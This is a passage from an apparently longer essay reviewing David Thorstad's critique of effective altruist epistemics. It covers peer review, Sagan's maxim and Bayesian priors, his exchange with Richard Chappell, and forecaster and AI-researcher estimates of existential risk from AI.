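METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) did pass peer review, appearing in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. METR had posted the paper that March, so Bouchard can still say that the public saw the results before referees approved them. But the referees accepted the study even though most of its longer tasks had no measured human completion times, and METR's own staff later explained the problem most clearly. Paying three reviewers in advance might have produced that explanation sooner, but METR would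 still have had to pay people to do the tasks to get the missing measurements. The case also weakens the complaint that peer review is too slow, since conference review took months rather than years.

### When editors reject a whole subject

Thorstad has experienced the faults of peer review himself. The editor who rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems described the arguments it criticised as ranging from "silly napkin-math" to "speculative metaphysics". Thorstad says leading journals most often reject his criticisms of effective altruism because the referees or editors find the arguments he criticises too weak to deserve an answer.

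Journals can't publish a rebuttal to every bad argument, and if the editor was right about these, peer review worked as it should. But Thorstad regards the best of the power-seeking results, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, as "mathematically sophisticated and academically rigorous", although he disputes what follows from them. Donors and researchers also act on such arguments, so a published rebuttal would be useful to them even if philosophers thought it too easy.

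Thorstad says he mostly chooses arguments whose proponents have placed them in top journals or conferences, because academics distrust other arguments and answering them does little for a career. The singularity hypothesis met this standard through the work of the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, and the power-seeking theorems met it through NeurIPS. Thorstad explained this in December 2024, when Jonas Hallgren, a reader who works on AI safety, asked why he had not dealt with later arguments, including an evolutionary case for expecting AI systems to seek power. Thorstad replied that the evolutionary case was a different argument and would need a separate paper. He said he would answer it if it reached a top journal or conference, but he doubted it would.

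This is a sensible way for a busy philosopher to choose his work, but combined with the editor's policy, it can leave arguments unanswered. Thorstad does not respond to an argument that never reaches a leading venue, and if he did, a journal might refuse to print his reply. Believers can then truthfully say that no expert has refuted the argument, and sceptics can truthfully say that no expert takes it seriously.

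The rule may exclude good arguments, because there is some evidence that good journals don't reliably publish them. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported on an experiment in which they resubmitted 12 published articles, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had already printed them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. A dozen articles in one field is a small sample, and the experiment is old. In November 2025 a researcher reported on LessWrong that journals had rejected a paper on transformative AI seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, a journal devoted to studying the future, said that the topic was outside its scope, which is a different reason from poor quality. We have only the author's account of these rejections.

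Even a journal with perfect referees would reject good papers if it lacked room for them. Suppose it receives 100 papers, of which 30 are excellent, and has room for 10. If it prints only excellent papers, it still rejects 20 of them, so 22% of the rejected papers are excellent, compared with 30% of all submissions. In this example, rejection is very weak evidence about a paper's quality, though acceptance is strong evidence. Rationalists often don't submit their arguments to journals, and in those cases an argument's absence from journals is even weaker evidence against it. Thorstad's rule is therefore a reasonable guide to which arguments are worth answering first, but the ones he leaves out aren't necessarily bad.

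### Thorstad's own papers and the Unjournal

Effective altruists may pay little attention to a paper even if it has passed peer review. The reader mhendric, who had asked for new numerical models, complained that this happened to one of Thorstad's papers on existential risk. It appeared in *Ethics*, which mhendric compared to *Science* or *Nature* for a natural scientist. But mhendric saw no response from Open Philanthropy or the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and thought the movement had briefly acknowledged the paper and then ignored it.

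That is one reader's impression, and not everyone ignored Thorstad. In the same update, he thanks Toby Ord for introducing many of the models used in another of his papers. But if mhendric is right about the organisations, slow review only partly explains their trouble with journals, because they could have read and answered Thorstad's papers without submitting anything to a journal.

Some effective altruists want expert review without journals. An early *Proposal* on the EA Forum argued that the movement's researchers could get the feedback, quality control and outside credibility they want from a system that doesn't let publishers profit by restricting access. The Unjournal, a non-profit organisation, now runs such a system. It chooses research that is already freely available, pays experts to evaluate it, publishes their evaluations and lets the authors respond. It asks junior researchers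 for permission first but evaluates influential work by prominent authors whether or not they agree. It has also planned to evaluate at least one piece of research from each organisation in its field that has received more than about $300,000 from funders linked to effective altruism.

Review by The Unjournal would meet some of Thorstad's conditions. The reviewers are specialists, and a prominent author can't prevent a negative review from appearing. But they review the work after it is public and can't make anyone revise it. The Unjournal also gets money from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on existential risk, so it isn't fully independent of the movement. It concentrates on economics and other quantitative social science, which leaves out most technical research on AI safety.

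## Extraordinary claims, stated probabilities and forecasts

In Part 6 of *Epistemics*, Thorstad adopts the principle, popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A bold claim is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so weak evidence leaves it improbable. Showing that the claim is physically possible, or that a few considerations support it, is not enough.

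Thorstad thinks effective altruists make several extraordinary claims. One, which he calls existential risk pessimism, is that humanity now faces very high existential risk. Another, the time of perils hypothesis, is that the risk is high now but may soon fall by many orders of magnitude. He also includes ambitious expectations for the growth of AI and of the world economy.

Longtermists need the time of perils hypothesis because if risk stayed high, there would be little future to protect. Thorstad explained this to Pierson and Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. At a steady 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving 27 centuries.

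Thorstad's first example of a bold claim on thin evidence is a blog post about UFOs by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson counts more than 100,000 reported sightings since 1940 and guesses that at least a thousand are dramatic and hard to explain, with objects that outperform any known technology. He thinks honest mistakes can explain only a modest fraction of these, and that hoaxes on such a scale would take a huge conspiracy. He therefore gives substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, have amazing devices. Thorstad accepts the point about hoaxes but can find no argument for the claim about mistakes, since Hanson just tells readers who disagree to "Pay more attention?"

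Thorstad is right that Hanson's argument is missing a step. A thousand baffling reports out of 100,000 is only 1%, and Hanson doesn't estimate how often honest mistakes would produce such baffling reports.

The other example is Yudkowsky's confidence about the Bank of Japan, so neither example concerns AI. Thorstad ends the post by asking effective altruists for their evidence on existential risk and AI growth, but doesn't examine any of it there.

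### How much the starting point matters

Bayes' rule gives Sagan's saying a precise form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

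Suppose two people see evidence for a claim with a likelihood ratio of 10. The first starts with odds of 1 to 999, or 0.1%, and ends with odds of 10 to 999, or about 1%. The second starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, and ends with odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. They agree about the strength of the evidence, yet one still thinks the claim is almost certainly false and the other thinks it is slightly more likely true than false. The first person would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds.

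Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that all of his disagreement with effective altruists is about priors. He said that within an hour of talking, both sides usually agree there isn't much evidence for the time of perils hypothesis or for existential risk from AI. He then calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither side has more reasons to offer. These are his recollections of private conversations, and someone who finds the power-seeking theorems convincing would presumably concede less. But if he is right, the dispute is largely about what makes a claim extraordinary.

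### What makes a claim extraordinary

In Part 6, Thorstad introduces the claims as ones that "most observers regard as extraordinary". When Pierson and Gibert asked him for a definition, he said he just meant implausible, and admitted people wouldn't like the answer.

Some rationalists use a different test, which Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* sets out independently of Thorstad. On this test, a claim is extraordinary if it includes precise details that nothing yet supports, or if it violates a deep regularity in how the world works. It isn't extraordinary just because it would have enormous consequences or because few people believe it.

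If someone predicted global warming from physics alone, before seeing any temperature records, the consequences would be huge, and the prediction might contradict a familiar pattern, such as a country's summers never averaging above 30°C. But it would follow from how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, which is a more basic and much more exact regularity. The prediction would therefore be ordinary, and ordinary evidence would be enough to confirm it.

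Arbital also separates doubts about a claim from doubts about the person making it. A stranger who offers to rent you a flat in New York may be running a scam, so you should want more evidence than their word, but owning a flat there is ordinary. The stranger's possible motive to lie lowers the likelihood ratio of their testimony without changing the prior. Most of Thorstad's complaints about money and deference also affect the likelihood ratio and not the prior.

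Counting observers has another problem. Pierson and Gibert cited surveys in which ordinary Americans and Chinese people put existential risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7. If those answers are sincere, most observers may not find claims of high risk extraordinary. Thorstad replied that such estimates are mostly noise. He may be right, but if popular opinion is noise, he can't use it to show that a claim is extraordinary either.

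Arbital's test is the better one, but it doesn't always favour effective altruists. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad breaks the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis into four parts: risk is now startlingly high, perhaps 10–20% this century; it will drop dramatically within a few centuries; the drop will be four or five orders of magnitude; and risk will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. If someone gave the first part a 30% chance, and each later part 30% assuming the earlier ones were true, the whole hypothesis would get 0.8%. At 10% each, it would get 1 in 10,000. The hypothesis is so detailed that it is improbable by the rationalists' own standard.

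The fear that AI will cause a catastrophe this century involves much less detail, since it requires no view about the next million years. It is harder to say which regularity such a catastrophe would violate. Thorstad points out that many species last for millions of years, and that he can name only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on a single island. A believer could answer that no species has ever faced machines more capable than itself, and that humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Arbital's advice is to prefer the deeper regularity, but nobody understands the behaviour of future AI as well as physicists understand carbon dioxide.

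Thorstad also argues for a low prior on the grounds that each danger we rule out should lower our estimate of the total risk. Researchers have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and mostly concluded that these are unlikely to kill everyone. Effective altruists now place most of the risk in engineered pandemics and AI, which are much harder to study. Thorstad calls this shift "regression to the inscrutable".

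Gibert compared this to checking a book for errors. If we know that one of 50 sentences is false and the first 49 turn out to be true, the last must be false. But if we don't know that the book contains an error, 49 true sentences are a reason to trust the fiftieth. Thorstad agreed, and said we have no independent reason to think the total risk is high. The argument is sound but limited, because asteroids and AI have less in common than two sentences by the same author, so the safety of one is weak evidence that the other is safe.

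### The exchange with Richard Chappell

In Part 10, published on 26 December 2025, Thorstad criticises the philosopher Richard Chappell. Chappell answered on the EA Forum the same day, and Thorstad replied there on 29 December.

Chappell had argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Suppose we are 99% confident in a model on which a project is worth 1 unit, and 1% confident in a model on which it is worth a million. The project's expected value is about 10,000 units, but someone who calculates from the likelier model alone will get 1. Chappell calls this mistake the "best model fallacy", and thinks critics of longtermism often make it because they neglect uncertainty about their own models.

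Chappell's evidence against Thorstad is a paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that existential risk pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell replied that this conclusion requires the hypothesis to have a negligible probability, because even an unlikely hypothesis can dominate the expected value calculation.

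Thorstad answers in Part 10 that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. He offers the "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^-100. Most detailed stories about the future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another. Longtermists therefore need an argument for the 1%. And if they give only 1% to each of four separate assumptions that a project's value depends on, the project's expected value falls by a factor of 100 million.

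The comparison with carols is unfair, as David Mathers explained in a comment on the post. The carols story is far more specific, and hardly anyone would want it to happen, whereas people generally want humanity to survive and might keep wanting that for millions of years.

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who thought the real figure was negligible. He also objected to the demand for extensive argument. He wrote that reasonable people disagree about what is plausible at the outset, and that treating one's own priors as the default is "just stacking the deck".

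Chappell was right about the logic. Mathers reread the paper and agreed that it didn't clearly make the point about negligible probability, though he doubted that Thorstad misunderstood it. But the logic doesn't determine how probable the second model is, so the two philosophers are again disagreeing about priors. If the model deserves a probability of 10^-10 instead of 1%, its million units add only a ten-thousandth of a unit to the total.

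### Should a sceptic state a probability?

Thorstad gave several reasons for leaving his own probabilities out of his papers. He wrote that the papers' arguments don't justify any particular figure, and that referees would make him remove one. He also wrote that readers start from very different priors and that academics dislike being told what to think.

Thorstad gave Pierson and Gibert a further reason for not offering a number. He argues that a forecast combines some truth with random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community, and that truth is only a small part of a forecast about the distant future. He therefore thinks readers should almost completely ignore any number he gave, but he is confident that they wouldn't.

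Thorstad raised a similar worry in his opening post, where he asked whether stating credences makes writers seem too certain and causes opinions to converge too early. Both could easily happen, because a 10% estimate looks the same whether it comes from decades of records or a minute's thought, and a number is easier to copy than a chain of reasoning.

But probabilities given in words can leave more room for dispute than numbers do. In December 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) applied Sagan's maxim to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. One commenter replied that many of those experts could still believe there was a chance of 10% or more,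 which would be enough to justify work on AI safety. Another pointed out that the survey didn't show whether they did. The survey would have settled this if it had asked the experts for percentages.

The same vagueness makes Thorstad's view harder to test. "Inconclusive" could mean 5% or 10^-15, and Chappell's argument may succeed at the first figure but fail at the second. Thorstad has occasionally been more specific. Pierson and Gibert reminded him that he had said on another podcast that, if he had to give a figure, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Toby Ord's 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe this century. That suggests roughly 1 in 600. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 600 chance of extinction means about 13 million expected deaths, so on his own consequentialist premises this risk would matter a great deal if anyone could cheaply reduce it. His papers would be more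 useful if readers knew his estimate.

Thorstad could avoid false precision by giving a range. He himself mentions that many philosophers represent deep uncertainty with an interval or a set of probabilities, and that governments and oil companies plan around scenarios instead of forecasts. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, would show readers how much he doubts a claim without implying that he knows the exact figure.

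### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

None of the ten posts is about forecasting, so we have to look elsewhere to see whether the community's credences are unusually high. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most relevant study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political and economic events, and 80 specialists in AI and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, and they could earn rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

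The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median specialist gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the specialists weren't an independent check on effective altruists.

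When Pierson and Gibert mentioned such figures, Thorstad replied that individual forecasts were "all over the place" and that averaging inflates small probabilities. The second point applies to means but much less to medians. If nine people say 0.01% and one says 10%, the mean is about 1%, but the median is 0.01%. He doubts, more persuasively, that people who predict events a year or two ahead can also predict the fate of humanity.

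The institute later scored some of the short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but they don't show that the specialists' higher estimates are right, because the institute found no clear link between short-term accuracy and estimates of extinction risk.

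Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of AI researchers in general, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. But only about 15% of the people contacted responded, and the forecasts were unstable. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. Thorstad would call that noise, though the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys was a good reason for people to change their minds.

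In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. That is about twice the typical researcher's figure and 26 times the typical superforecaster's, although his estimate also covers permanent disasters that leave people alive. Many AI researchers share this high estimate. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom is much further from either group's views.

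### AI progress since 2023

In October 2023, Thorstad listed ambitious expectations for AI among extraordinary claims, but he didn't say which rates of growth he had in mind. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so anyone who doubted in 2023 that AI would improve this quickly was wrong.

More recent doubts have also weakened. In December 2025 Bouchard wrote that the arrival of AGI was "not even close", and noted that forecasters kept postponing it, including the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, whose date had slipped to 2029. In November 2026 that team, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts earlier. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is still only a forecast,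 but postponement is no longer evidence against it.

Chappell had argued that progress should change the prior itself, because superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone and many experts take the possibility seriously than in a decade picked at random. Another forum user answered with Sagan's maxim, adding that neural networks and the main methods of training them were old ideas, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, a network design from 2017. Mathers leaned towards Chappell's view but admitted that he couldn't prove how many more leaps AGI would require. Systems built largely on those old ideas have continued to improve since then, which supports Chappell's view.

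Self-accelerating growth is a bolder claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Neither statement comes close to showing that AI will soon be hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person.

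Thorstad also distinguishes fast progress from catastrophe. When Pierson and Gibert credited effective altruists with warning early about pandemics and AI, he replied that the movement had predicted existential catastrophes, and none has happened. He also recalled that Yudkowsky, who now expects superintelligence to kill everyone, once expected self-replicating nanobots to do so unless someone built a superintelligence first.

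Even so, progress should make most sceptics somewhat more worried. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a 20% chance that AI would far surpass humans this century, and a 5% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe if it did. Those figures imply a 1% risk from such systems. If recent progress has raised the first figure to 80% and left the second unchanged, the implied risk is now 4%. A sceptic who already expected very capable AI, and doubted only that it would turn on us or escape our control, has much less reason to revise their estimate.
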